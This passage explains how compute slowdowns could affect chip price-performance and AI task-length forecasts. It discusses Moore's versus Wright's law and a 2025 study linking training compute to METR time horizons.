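Projections that keep price-performance growing at a fixed rate while spending slows assume Moore's law, and would be far too high if Wright's law were correct. The table probably overstates this error, though. AI chips share factories and manufacturing methods with phone and computer chips, so manufacturers would keep gaining experience from making those. Growth in cumulative production would also slow gradually.

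The same problem affects forecasts of AI ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that progress will depend more on better algorithms if companies cut investment. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need computing for their experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR. Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which the growth of computing slows after about 2028, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. Reaching an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years.

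Computing and task length both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so the historical record alone cannot show that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used nearly the same methods for every size. Models trained with more computing could handle longer tasks, and the relationship was similar in both families, although it weakened somewhat for the largest models. This is better evidence than two parallel trends, but it comes from only two families and tests only the effect of training compute. The claim that algorithms would also improve more slowly depends on the assumption that computing, not the number of researchers, limits research. If AI systems could do much of the research and needed few large experiments, the delays would be shorter.
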